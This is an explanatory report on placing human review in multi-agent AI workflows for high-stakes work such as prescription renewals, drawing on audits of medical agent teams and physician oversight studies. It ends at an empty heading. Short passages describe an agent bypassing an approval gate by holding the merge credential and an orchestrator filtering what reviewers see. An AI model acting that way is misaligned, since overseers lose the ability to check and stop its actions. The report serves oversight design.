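# Where human oversight should sit in multi-agent AI systems for high-stakes work

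## Multi-agent workflows and the points where a person can step in

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person can check, correct or stop what the system does. When one AI model answers one question, the obvious point for a person to step in is before the answer is used. When several AI agents split a task, such as renewing a prescription or clearing a payment, there are more points to choose from because work passes from agent to agent before it takes effect. In final sign-off, a person approves, edits or rejects the finished output. In adjudication, a person decides a case on which the agents have reached different answers. In escalation, a person takes over a case or step that a rule, a score or an agent has flagged as risky or uncertain. Each of these is a placement, meaning the point in the workflow at which a person reviews or decides.

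The word "agent" has no agreed definition, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), but most definitions include some independent planning, decision-making and action over several steps. *Building effective agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, reserves the word for models that direct their own steps and tool use, and calls a system a "workflow" if its language models follow paths fixed in code. The broader sense is more useful for oversight because a reviewer has much the same problem in both cases. Here, an agent is an AI model given a role, and often tools, that carries out part of a task. A multi-agent system is several agents that pass work to one another or discuss it to produce one result. Many such systems have an orchestrator, which assigns work and merges results. Designers divide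 the work partly so that each agent can specialise and partly, as IMDA notes, so that each can have its own permissions, so an agent that reads patients' messages need not be able to send anything to a pharmacy.

### Chain, panel and hierarchy

In a chain, agents work one after another, and each takes the previous agent's output as its input. *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026) describes a typical chain in which a planner writes a plan, a solver carries it out, a critic reviews the solution and a last agent issues the answer. Designers can put an automatic check or a person at any hand-off. A person at the end of the chain sees only the last output, unless the designer has kept the earlier ones.

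In a panel, several agents work on the same question. They may answer separately and vote, or read one another's answers and revise their own before voting. Other panels end with a judge. In designs that *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) surveys, a designated agent reads the whole debate and decides the answer, though in some of them it sees only a summary written by another agent. Panels routinely produce disagreement, so they are a natural place for adjudication. But the vote or the judge automatically reduces that disagreement to a single answer, even when the agents split two to one. A person can adjudicate only if the designer sends split cases out before that happens.

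In a hierarchy, an orchestrator breaks the task into parts, hands them to worker agents and combines their results. Larger systems add layers of managers between the orchestrator and the workers, as *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) describes. Zhao, Foo and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks*, treat the single coordinator and the layered tree as separate types, and warn that a central agent is a bottleneck and a single point of failure. Both types have the same drawback for a reviewer, because results are merged on the way up and a person at the top reads only what is left after merging. Many real systems mix the three arrangements.

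### One repeat prescription, step by step

The clinic described here is invented, but a pilot in Utah has used AI for real prescription renewals. A 68-year-old woman asks through the clinic's app for another three months of ramipril, a blood-pressure drug, and adds that she has been feeling a bit washed out. The intake agent turns her message into a structured request (name, drug, dose, quantity) and files the remark under "other comments". The records agent pulls her medication list, test results and letters. She has taken the same dose of ramipril for four years. Three weeks ago a hospital doctor added spironolactone, a heart drug, and her last potassium test is fourteen months old. The clinic allows a repeat if the dose is unchanged and a doctor has seen the patient within the year, so the records agent returns "renew".

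The drug-interaction agent returns "hold". Both drugs can raise blood potassium. Doctors do prescribe them together, but with blood tests, and nobody has tested her since she started the second drug. An orchestrator merges the two results by treating the "hold" as a warning to print. The drafting agent writes the order and a two-line summary, and the clinic's software sends the order to the pharmacy.

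Final sign-off would come after the draft and before the order leaves the clinic. The doctor would see a completed order, a summary such as "interaction noted, potassium monitoring advised", and buttons to approve, edit or reject. The doctor would see the patient's remark about feeling washed out, which may be a symptom of high potassium, only if the summary included it or the doctor opened the original message. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) gives almost the same set-up as its example of the highest of four levels, agents under human supervision. In that example, the system assembles prior results, drafts an order and queues it for sign-off.

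Adjudication would come one step earlier, when one agent returns "renew" and the other returns "hold". The doctor would see both verdicts and the reasons for them, but no draft. This works only because both agents answer the same question, whether the renewal may go ahead. If the records agent only fetched documents, as it would in a plain chain, the drug-interaction agent would have no verdict to contradict. If the hospital's letter had never reached the clinic's files, both agents would have returned "renew" and the doctor would not have been alerted. This is a shared error, a mistake that several agents make together, so no disagreement reveals it.

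Escalation can come at any step. Suppose the clinic has a rule that a potassium test more than twelve months old stops a ramipril renewal. The case would stop at the records step, and the doctor would see the date of the test and the reason for the stop, but no interaction warning, because the drug-interaction agent would not yet have run. A score could also trigger a stop, such as the intake agent's low confidence in its reading of the dose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines several triggers in one rule, which escalates if the estimated chance of success is below a set threshold, the action is irreversible, or its cost exceeds what the system may spend alone. If the clinic used this rule and classed every pharmacy order as irreversible, every renewal would go to the doctor, just as it would under final sign-off.

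There are two other positions besides these three. In live supervision, a person watches the system work and can stop it. The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (lead writers Casper, Mindermann and Galeev, 2026) gives the example of "watch mode" in OpenAI's Operator agent, which required a person's active attention on sensitive sites such as email. At the clinic, a pharmacist would follow the agents' steps on a screen. In retrospective review, a person checks decisions after they have taken effect. The pharmacist might reread a sample of last week's renewals, call the woman in for a blood test and get the rule changed, but the woman would already have taken the tablets.

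Writers use these names inconsistently. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) uses "post-execution review" for a pattern where the agent acts and a person inspects the result before the system commits it or continues. This is the same as final sign-off if nothing has yet taken effect outside the system.

### What a placement settles

Where a person steps in determines which cases reach them, what evidence comes with those cases, whether the action can still be undone, and how many cases one person must read. The table shows these for the clinic on a day with 220 renewal requests. The counts are invented.

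| Position | Cases that reach the person | Evidence | Can the action still be undone? | Cases to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final sign-off | All | Finished order and summary | Yes, the order has not left | 220 |
| Adjudication | Those with conflicting verdicts | Both verdicts and their reasons | Yes | 15 |
| Escalation | Those that trip a rule or score, or that an agent refers | The step in question and the reason for the stop | Yes, if the stop precedes the action | 30 |
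| Live supervision | All, while they run | A stream of steps | Only if the person reacts in time | 220 |
| Retrospective review | A sample | The stored record | No, though the clinic can limit the harm | 20 |

The designer does not always control the first column. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes two ways a decision can reach a person. Some checkpoints are conditions that the designer declares in advance and the system enforces. Other requests for review arise while the agents run and go to the orchestrator, which decides whether to pass them on. For those requests, part of the system under review controls what the reviewer sees. The problem grows when the agents come from different suppliers, and the *Singapore Consensus* companion report makes whoever operates the orchestration layer responsible for keeping oversight coherent along the chain.

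A reviewer can be shown too much evidence as well as too little. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in a single command, while a person who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds. What the system stores also matters, because approval often happens in a separate tool, and *Guarded Commits* (2026) warns that the workflow's log may then keep the decision without the evidence behind it. If the renewal later harmed the patient, an investigator could tell that the doctor clicked "approve" but not whether the potassium warning was on the screen.

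An agent that asks only after committing an irreversible action gives the person what Zhu and Cai call "notification rather than control". A gate placed before the action can still fail if the agent can bypass it. *Guarded Commits* uses the example of an agent that writes software and proposes to merge it into a shared codebase. If the agent holds the credential for merging, it can merge without approval. The clinic has the same problem if the drafting agent can reach the pharmacy without going through the doctor.

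The number of cases limits how much attention each can get. At two minutes a case, 220 renewals take seven hours and twenty minutes, which is a doctor's whole day. *Agent-Native Applications* cautions that review gets worse when requests are very frequent or come under time pressure. Long runs of correct drafts can also lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking. If the doctor reviews only the 30 escalated cases, they could spend ten minutes on each and finish in five hours. But the doctor would not see the other 190, so this approach depends on the rule escalating the right cases.

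### Catch rate and wrong-override rate

Two rates describe how well a reviewer handles the outputs that reach them. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and the wrong-override rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer makes wrong.

Suppose 20 of the clinic's 220 drafts are wrong and 200 are right. Under final sign-off, the doctor reads them all, corrects 14 of the 20 wrong drafts and introduces errors into 4 of the 200 right ones. The catch rate is 14/20, or 70%, and the wrong-override rate is 4/200, or 2%. Ten faulty prescriptions go out: six the doctor missed and four the doctor created.

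In the same example under escalation, the doctor sees only 30 of the 220 cases. Ten of those 30 would have ended in a wrong prescription. The doctor corrects nine of them and spoils none of the other 20, so the catch rate is 90% and the wrong-override rate is zero. Both rates have improved, but eleven wrong prescriptions still go out, because the doctor missed one and never saw ten others. Both rates cover only the cases that reach the reviewer, so a comparison of placements also needs the number of errors that don't.

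A log of clicks is not enough to measure either rate. IMDA recommends that organisations monitor people's response times and how often they override agents, to guard against automation bias. Under final sign-off, the clinic's log would show that 18 of 220 drafts were changed, about 8%, but not which 14 changes were good and which 4 were bad. Somebody has to establish the right answer independently, for example by having pharmacists reread a sample without seeing the doctor's decision. Under adjudication, the reviewer receives two answers instead of one, so changes have to be counted against the answer that the system would have released on its own.

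Most of the available evidence concerns one placement of the human reviewer at a time, and much of it comes from single AI systems or from teams of human readers. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, argue that evaluation in a clinic may now need to cover an orchestrated sequence of models, data sources, tools and human interventions rather than one model with one output. A direct test of placements would run the same cases through the same agents, change only where the person steps in, and count the faulty outputs that left the workflow. Such tests are scarce, so one can infer little about one placement from the catch rate at another without knowing which cases reached the reviewer and what the reviewer saw.

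## How errors start and spread between agents

Whether a reviewer can catch an error depends on where it began and what later agents did with it. Suppose the woman in the clinic example had also written that she now takes her ramipril only every other day. The intake agent records "ramipril 5 mg daily". The records agent compares this with her medication list, finds the same drug and dose, and returns "dose unchanged". The drafting agent then describes her as "stable on 5 mg daily for four years". Only the intake agent misread anything. The later agents worked correctly from the text they received, but each made the mistake look better supported. The doctor ends up with an order and a summary that match each other and the records.

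*Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists seven ethical problems, including this kind of spread and the difficulty of tracing a harm back to one agent. It is a narrative review of 21 articles, eight of which are themselves reviews, and it gives no rates. Rates have to come from studies of agents' logs.

### From a misreading to an agreed answer

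The most detailed of these studies is *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* by Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), which introduces an audit method called MedAgentAudit. The study covers six designs for teams of medical agents. In one of them, MedAgents, agents with roles such as radiologist or surgeon analyse a case, another agent merges their opinions into a report, and the specialists review the report. They repeat this until they agree or reach a limit on rounds. Another, ReConcile, has no merging agent and ends with a vote weighted by confidence.

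To list what goes wrong, the researchers first collected 3,600 logs of teams at work. They had a language model label the errors in 720 of them and asked two clinical experts to merge the labels into ten kinds of failure. Two experts then read a further 360 logs and found no new kind. Agreement between the two was good, with a kappa of 0.76 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

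They then ran the six designs on 100 questions from each of six medical datasets, with four models per dataset, for a total of 14,400 cases. Half the cases were text questions and half asked about a medical image. All agents in a team ran on the same model. A separate AI auditor read the log at fixed steps and answered yes or no to whether a given failure had occurred, without altering the run.

In 16.63% of cases, an agent reported something that the text or image did not support. In one case, the first agent to examine a pathology image chose the correct option but described a specimen label as a surgical clamp and the picture as a view of an operation. Later agents reasoned from that description, and the team agreed unanimously on the wrong option. An automatic check of the first agent's answer would have missed the error because the answer was correct, so somebody had to compare the description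 with the image to catch it.

Discussion seldom corrected such errors. In 98.42% of cases, at least one agent repeated an earlier view without adding new information or correcting anything, and the auditor found this in 86.89% of individual checks. These figures show that a second or third AI opinion may involve little independent checking. They are not error rates, since an agent that repeats a correct view does no harm. In one case, the agents had to determine whether ultrasound guidance had an advantage across all of a study's patients. The benefit appeared only in a subgroup of 52, and there was none in the other 188. The first agents treated the subgroup result as the answer, and the reviewing agent restated it. Specialist roles did not reliably help either. In 42.73% of cases, an agent failed to produce the reasoning that its assigned role called for.

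Some reviews did work. In a case about placing breathing tubes aboard a helicopter, a reviewing agent changed the course of the discussion by pointing out that 30 attempts might be too few to justify dismissing two misplaced tubes.

The merging step then determines how much of the discussion is kept. The auditor found authority bias in 28.76% of cases, meaning the merging agent accepted a claim because of who made it, or how expert it sounded, without checking it against the case. In one example, two specialist agents read a pelvic scan one way, but the merging agent followed the agent labelled "Radiology", which read it the other way. All the agents were the same model under different labels.

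The rate of authority bias rose from 35.30% at the first merging step to 63.23% at the second and 68.75% at the third. The overall rate is lower partly because it includes designs that merge opinions only once, such as HealthcareAgent at 10.6%. Teams generally go on to another round because they have not agreed, so the later figures come from a smaller and probably harder set of cases. The rise therefore doesn't prove that each extra round makes a team more deferential.

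In 5.11% of cases, a minority of the agents were right but the team adopted the majority's wrong view. For example, one agent saw enlarged ventricles on a brain scan, two read them as normal, and the merging agent kept the majority's reading. The 5.11% is a share of all cases audited for this failure, including those with no correct minority, so the rate must be higher among cases that had one, which are the cases where adjudication could have helped.

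Merging agents' outputs can also hide disagreements in their reasoning when their answers match. In one cancer question, three agents chose the same option but applied incompatible rules for staging lymph nodes. The merging agent called the differences a matter of terminology. Zhu and colleagues found neglected contradictions like this in 5.48% of cases.

### How far to trust these rates

The auditor was a language model, Gemini-3-Flash, so the researchers tested it against clinicians. For each of the ten failures, they drew 20 steps the auditor had flagged and 20 it had not. Three clinicians judged each step, and the majority decided. The clinicians rejected 48 of the 200 flags and found six failures among the 200 unflagged steps.

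Clinicians rejected 3 of 20 flags for repetition, 6 of 20 for suppressed minorities, and 7 of 20 each for authority bias and unsupported observations. If 35% of all authority-bias flags are wrong, the true rate might be nearer 19% of cases than the reported 29%. This estimate is rough because the clinicians checked only 20 authority-bias flags, and they judged single steps, whereas the reported rate counts whole cases. They also agreed only moderately with one another about authority bias (a kappa of 0.484).

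Missed failures have the opposite effect from false flags. Clinicians found two unsupported observations in 20 steps the auditor had not flagged. Unflagged steps greatly outnumber flagged ones, so if 10% of them really do contain this failure, the misses would roughly cancel out the false flags. The reported sensitivity of 0.965 does not settle this, because it comes from a sample with equal numbers of flagged and unflagged steps. I would treat the repetition figure as reliable and the other three as order-of-magnitude estimates.

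The cases were also simpler than clinical work: multiple-choice questions with fixed answers and no changing test results, patient preferences or clinician taking part. The six designs did not draw on live patient records, and Zhu and colleagues warn that teams with tools or record access may fail in further ways. The audit is good evidence that a misreading can spread through a team and become its consensus, but it can't be used to estimate how many of a clinic's renewals will go wrong.

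### The same failures outside medicine

Researchers have found similar patterns in agents that write software and do other general work. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sets out MAST, a general list of 14 failures in three groups: faults in the system's design, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of the result. The researchers derived the list by closely reading 150 logs, with a kappa of 0.88 between annotators, and the paper's published dataset has more than 1,600 logs from seven agent frameworks. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in an earlier version, the three groups accounted for 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30% of failures. Those shares depend on which frameworks the researchers chose, but they suggest that many faults exist before the agents communicate.

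*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches the three groups to three places for a check: the instructions each agent receives, the hand-offs between agents, and the criteria for calling the job finished. The fault in the clinic's orchestrator was in its instructions, because its designer had told it to treat a "hold" as a warning to be printed. A doctor could correct the resulting orders one at a time, but the fault would recur until somebody changed the instruction.

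The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) reports a classification of hand-off failures into data gaps, drifting references, corrupted signals and gaps in capability. If the patient's remark about feeling washed out never reached the drug-interaction agent, that would be a data gap. Hand-offs between organisations can also fail in other ways. MAST comes from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace, while *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes failures that arise only when agents have separate owners or private information, such as an agent never discovering what another can do. For instance, a clinic agent might never learn that the hospital's agent could supply the missing letter.

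*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to its own agents' logs and found that verification failures strongly predicted task failure. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives examples from case studies of forecasting agents. In one, the later agents in a chain gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier evidence had any substance. In another, a correct minority view collapsed under criticism from other agents. These are single cases, but they match what the medical audit found at scale.

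### Errors that agents share

So far the agents have infected one another. Shared errors also arise when agents make the same mistake separately.

Take two agents that each get 10% of renewals wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. If they are fully dependent, both are wrong in 10%. In between, with an individual error rate p and a correlation r between the two agents' errors, the chance that both are wrong is p² + r·p(1 − p). For 1,000 renewals and a plain choice between "renew" and "hold", that gives:

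| Correlation between errors | Both wrong, no disagreement | One wrong, agents disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 180 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 90 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

Both agents are equally accurate in every row. As their errors become more alike, a person who resolves their disagreements has fewer cases to read and misses more mistakes. A low disagreement rate alone is not evidence of quality, and a clinic that tracked only that rate would think the last row was the best.

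When a question has more than two possible answers, two agents can both be wrong and still disagree. The number of errors that raise no disagreement therefore depends on how often both agents are wrong and how often they then pick the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models pick the same wrong answer on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, pairs of models that both erred chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On the other, with 349 models and usually more options, the figure was 42%, against about 13% by chance. If two agents were both wrong in 55 cases and matched at the 60% rate, they would give the same wrong answer in 33 of them and raise no disagreement. In the other 22, the person adjudicating would receive two wrong answers.

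Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when company and architecture differed. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a second one is less likely to catch those that remain. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated the less accurate ones because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. A critic agent at the end of a chain can pass an error for the same reason.

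A newer test in law found even closer agreement. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so on about nine in ten of the questions the vote got wrong, a correct model was outvoted. Voting therefore discarded useful information about where the models disagreed, though a person reviewing every split among 15 models would have a lot to read.

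Some of this agreement may come from faulty test questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at questions that all 37 of its models missed, and found that models sometimes agreed on a "wrong" answer because the question was flawed. Such questions would inflate the measured correlations somewhat, but they seem unlikely to explain a gap of 60% against 33% across thousands of questions.

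### Arrangements that spread or contain errors

How agents are linked affects how far an error travels. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models an error like an infection. In the simplified version of its model, β is the rate at which an error passes along a link between agents, and δ is the rate at which agents drop it. ρ(A) measures how densely the agents are linked (the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which agents read which others). An error spreads at first if βρ(A) > δ.

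When three agents all read one another, ρ(A) is 2. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent's chance of picking up the error from any one colleague (β) is 0.2 and its chance of dropping the error (δ) is 0.3. The error still spreads, because β × ρ(A) is 0.4, which is more than δ. In the experiments, errors quickly reached most agents in systems with a central hub and built up more slowly in decentralised ones.

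In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) seem to find the opposite. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, holding tools, instructions and computing budget equal. By their measure, teams of independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, and teams under a central orchestrator 4.4 times. The findings probably differ because this orchestrator cross-checked the agents' work before combining it, whereas a hub that simply passes on what it receives gives every agent the same error. The merging agents in the medical audit often behaved like such a hub.

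The figure of 17.2 estimates, from the text the agents generated, how much extra work their coordination failures caused, not how many more wrong results they produced. The differences in failed tasks were far smaller. Single agents failed 53.4% of tasks on average, independent teams 63.0% and centralised teams 53.7%. In the paper's statistical model, error amplification had no significant effect of its own on performance. The independent teams were also a weak design, since their outputs went into one document with no vote or comparison. The study supports checking outputs before they are merged, but it doesn't provide a multiplier for use in risk assessments.

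It also has the best evidence in favour of teams. On a financial-analysis benchmark, a centralised team raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. One agent could read regulatory news while others read company filings or studied operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. Independent teams scored 17.0%, compared with 56.8% for the single agent. The average change across all six benchmarks was −0.3%. Adding agents tended to hurt performance when a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

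The medical results are just as mixed. The audit's accuracy table allows 144 comparisons between a team and the same model working alone. The team scored higher in 57, tied in 17 and scored lower in 70. The largest gain was ten points and the largest loss was fourteen, but each comparison used only 100 questions, so many of the smaller differences are probably noise. Teams in all six designs beat the single model for some combinations of model and dataset, so teamwork can help despite the process failures. Because of those failures, though, a designer should test the team against one good model before assuming that the agents check each other.

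Using different models for different agents to reduce shared errors has had modest results so far. Kim, Gu and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on a web-search task. The centralised teams scored 12.6 points below teams made up only of the stronger model, and the decentralised teams gained 2 points.

### What a person can see, and where

*MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without any hard error signal, so software that alerts a person only when something crashes will miss them. Whether a person can still notice the error depends on what kind of error it is and where they look.

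| Error | In the finished output | At a disagreement | At the intermediate step |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent misreads the source and others build on it | A consistent result, unless the person opens the source | Nothing, if every agent uses the misreading | The wrong reading, beside the source |
| A hand-off loses information | A gap that is easy to overlook | A conflict, if another agent still has the information | The text before and after the hand-off |
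| Agents share an error | An agreed answer | Nothing | Their reasons, which may look sound |
| A majority overrules a correct minority | The majority's answer, and the dissent only if the summary keeps it | Both answers, if the case goes out before the merge | The dissenting agent's evidence |
| Agents give one answer for incompatible reasons | One answer and a smooth explanation | Nothing, if the system compares only answers | The conflicting reasons |
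| The designer's instructions are faulty | The same fault in many outputs | Often nothing | The instruction and its effect |

It is hardest to see how an error arose from the finished output, but a reviewer at that stage can recover much of the lost evidence if the system supplies it. Zhu and colleagues recommend showing clinicians the agents' votes, the reasons for any dissent, any change of answer between rounds and the source for each observation. Xie and colleagues report that consensus among agents encourages clinicians to defer to it, so agreement shown without this information may do harm.

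Disagreement between agents exposes errors that only some of them make. Checking intermediate steps can expose nearly all the other errors, but a workflow has many steps, so there has to be some way to choose which ones a person reads. For the woman who takes her tablets every other day, the useful step to check is intake, where a person can compare her message with the structured request. An escalation rule based on the intake agent's confidence might well let the request through, because an agent that has misread a message can still be confident in its reading.

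## Final sign-off by a person

With final sign-off, every case goes to a person, so the system needs no rule for choosing which cases a person reads. In the clinic example, the doctor could release the ramipril order, add a blood test to it or send it back. Any of these can be the wrong choice. Releasing the order lets through any mistakes the agents made, changing it can introduce a mistake into a correct order, and sending back a correct order leaves the patient waiting for her tablets.

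Google has tested this placement with a multi-agent system for medical interviews. The test is unusually informative because independent physicians rated the work before and after the reviewer's edits.

### How g-AMIE hands a case to a physician

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a "guardrailed" version of Google's research system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer). The system interviews patients by text chat, but a physician must approve any diagnosis or treatment advice before the patient receives it. It uses three agents, all built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model.

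The dialogue agent takes the patient's history. It asks general questions until it can list some possible diagnoses, then asks questions that help tell them apart. Finally, it summarises its understanding and asks the patient to confirm it. The clinic's intake agent has no such step. If it had, the woman who takes her ramipril every other day could have corrected "5 mg daily" herself.

A guardrail agent screens each reply before it goes to the patient and rewrites any that contain individual medical advice. When the chat ends, a third agent writes a SOAP note, a standard medical record in four parts: Subjective (what the patient reports), Objective (measurements and test results), Assessment (the likely diagnoses) and Plan. It then drafts a message telling the patient the diagnosis and next steps.

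The physician reads all this on a screen that the researchers designed with ten outpatient doctors and named the "clinician cockpit". It shows the full chat on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The physician can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The chat lets the physician compare the note with the patient's own words, which a summary alone would not allow.

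The physician can also do this at any time after the interview. Vedadi and colleagues contrast it with Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan that works under live supervision. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can take over the conversation, so the service can handle only as many chats as there are doctors free to follow them.

### Sixty simulated consultations

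The researchers tested g-AMIE on 60 invented scenarios with known diagnoses. The actor playing each patient went through the scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The researchers told the clinicians to follow g-AMIE's rule against giving individual advice during the chat, and to write a note and a draft message afterwards. Raters found no individual advice in 90.0% of g-AMIE's consultations, 71.7% of the early-career physicians', and 91.7% of those by nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

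Twenty more experienced physicians, with a median of 12 years in practice, then reviewed the cases in the cockpit without knowing whether a person or g-AMIE had conducted the interview. *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025), Google's own summary of the study, reports that a separate group of physicians, also blinded, rated the results.

| Result | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
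|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis ranked first, by an automatic rater | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Reviewer's edits did not improve diagnostic quality | 93.3% | 80.0% | 83.3% |
| Experts rated the reviewer's decision appropriate | 50.0% | 40.0% | 28.3% |

g-AMIE produced the better raw material. It asked about 64.2% of the warning symptoms that examiners had listed for each scenario, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the control groups, and raters found its notes more complete, accurate and readable. Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier AMIE study. This compares two separate studies, so other differences between them may explain part of the saving. Within the new study, reviewers spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's cases than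 on the clinicians', probably because its notes were longer.

### What the physicians' edits changed

The edits improved the diagnostic quality of g-AMIE's notes in 4 of 60 scenarios, reduced it in 13 (21.7%) and left it unchanged in 43. Edits improved the quality of the early-career physicians' notes in 12 scenarios and the other clinicians' notes in 10.

Vedadi and colleagues point out that this could be partly regression to the mean, because a very good note has more room to get worse and a poor one has more room to improve. But on average, across all three groups, the reviewers thought 40% of the sections they read needed a change that mattered clinically. They often added urgent referrals or extra tests, and they shortened g-AMIE's notes, sometimes by deleting its reasons for a diagnosis. After their edits, g-AMIE's plans had better follow-up but less suitable tests.

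Some of the checking worked well. g-AMIE's notes contained invented or misremembered details at about the same rate as the clinicians' notes, and researchers who examined the edits found that reviewers consistently corrected them. In one case, g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely. A reviewer could catch this by comparing the note with the chat.

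The experts judged the reviewer's final decision appropriate in 30 of g-AMIE's 60 cases. In another 26, they said the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately, and in 4 there was too little information to decide. Yet the reviewers accepted 56 of the 60 messages. A high acceptance rate is therefore a poor measure of how many errors reviewers stop. The same caution applies to the physician-agreement figures from Utah's renewal pilot.

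Several features of the study may have made the reviewers look worse than they would be in practice. The reviewers had no training in the task, and Vedadi and colleagues expect trained reviewers to do better. They also could not phone the patient, order a test and wait for the result, or do anything else beyond the cockpit's two options. The scenarios did not specify the clinic's equipment or referral routes, so a reviewer and a rater could picture different settings and disagree about the right plan.

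Other features of the study may have made the reviewers look better than they would in practice. They knew they were in a study, had no patients waiting, and had not spent months reading mostly correct notes. Even so, they found the work mentally demanding. Text chat with an actor also leaves out what a doctor would learn from seeing and examining a real patient. I would rely on the study's finding that physician edits can fail to improve an AI's diagnoses, but not on the exact percentages.

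### When a person improves on the AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) had already found a similar pattern with single AI systems by pooling 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to gain when the people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. g-AMIE's reviewers fit this pattern, since their edits helped the weaker notes more often than the stronger ones.

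Medical trials since then have been more favourable to AI assistance, but they haven't changed the overall conclusion. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that physicians with access to GPT-4 did not do significantly better than those using conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well alone. A later meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, found that clinicians with a language model did better on average than those without one on several measures of diagnosis. The effects varied widely, and many of the underlying studies had a substantial risk of bias.

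In a trial reported in *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked 101 US generalist physicians to write management plans for cases based on real requests for specialist advice. Each physician wrote two plans without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, but the assisted physicians still scored below many AI systems working alone.

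In the chat records, GPT-5.4 had often made a good recommendation that the physician then left out. If the physicians had added all of the model's suggestions, useful or not, to their own plans, the combined plans would have beaten both their original plans and the model's. The physicians therefore had something to contribute that the model lacked. Their plans were worse than they could have been because they discarded good advice, which is a different problem from accepting bad advice.

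These physicians were writing plans with an assistant, whereas a person giving final sign-off receives a finished plan. In a part of the same study that is closer to sign-off, Wu and colleagues had one AI model revise another's answer and found that the gain depended on having a strong model in the last position. If the same holds for people, a clinic should not assume that a generalist will improve an AI's answer to a specialist's question. The generalist's advantage may instead be knowing the patient or noticing that a record is missing.

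### Drafts in everyday use

In ordinary practice, clinicians are much less willing to use an AI's draft. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the logs of 75 health professionals at a large New York health system, whose software drafted replies to patients' messages. The professionals used 19.4% of the drafts. Better prompts raised the rate from 12% to 20%. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response, so staff had more to read.

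The gap between 19.4% and g-AMIE's 93.3% is a poor measure of the difference in draft quality, because staff in New York could ignore a draft and write their own reply, while g-AMIE's reviewers had to send the message, edited or not, or arrange another consultation. But other live trials of drafted replies have had similar trouble. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found low use, a near-universal need for edits and inconsistent time savings. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, in which drafts often lacked clinical context and could add editing work.

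Clinicians seem to filter out many bad drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automatic checker to count errors in 132 drafts that clinicians had used and 1,438 that they had discarded. It found 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded one. But a few subtle errors were more common in the used drafts, including failure to tell a patient to seek more urgent care. That difference was only 1.1 percentage points, or one or two messages in 132, so it is weak evidence on its own.

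Wu and colleagues tested AI systems on their consultation cases and found that more than 80% of severe errors were omissions, such as a missing test or referral. Omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch than a wrong dose, which is at least written down. A doctor reading a fluent, otherwise correct summary will notice a missing potassium test only if they think of the test themselves.

### Automation bias

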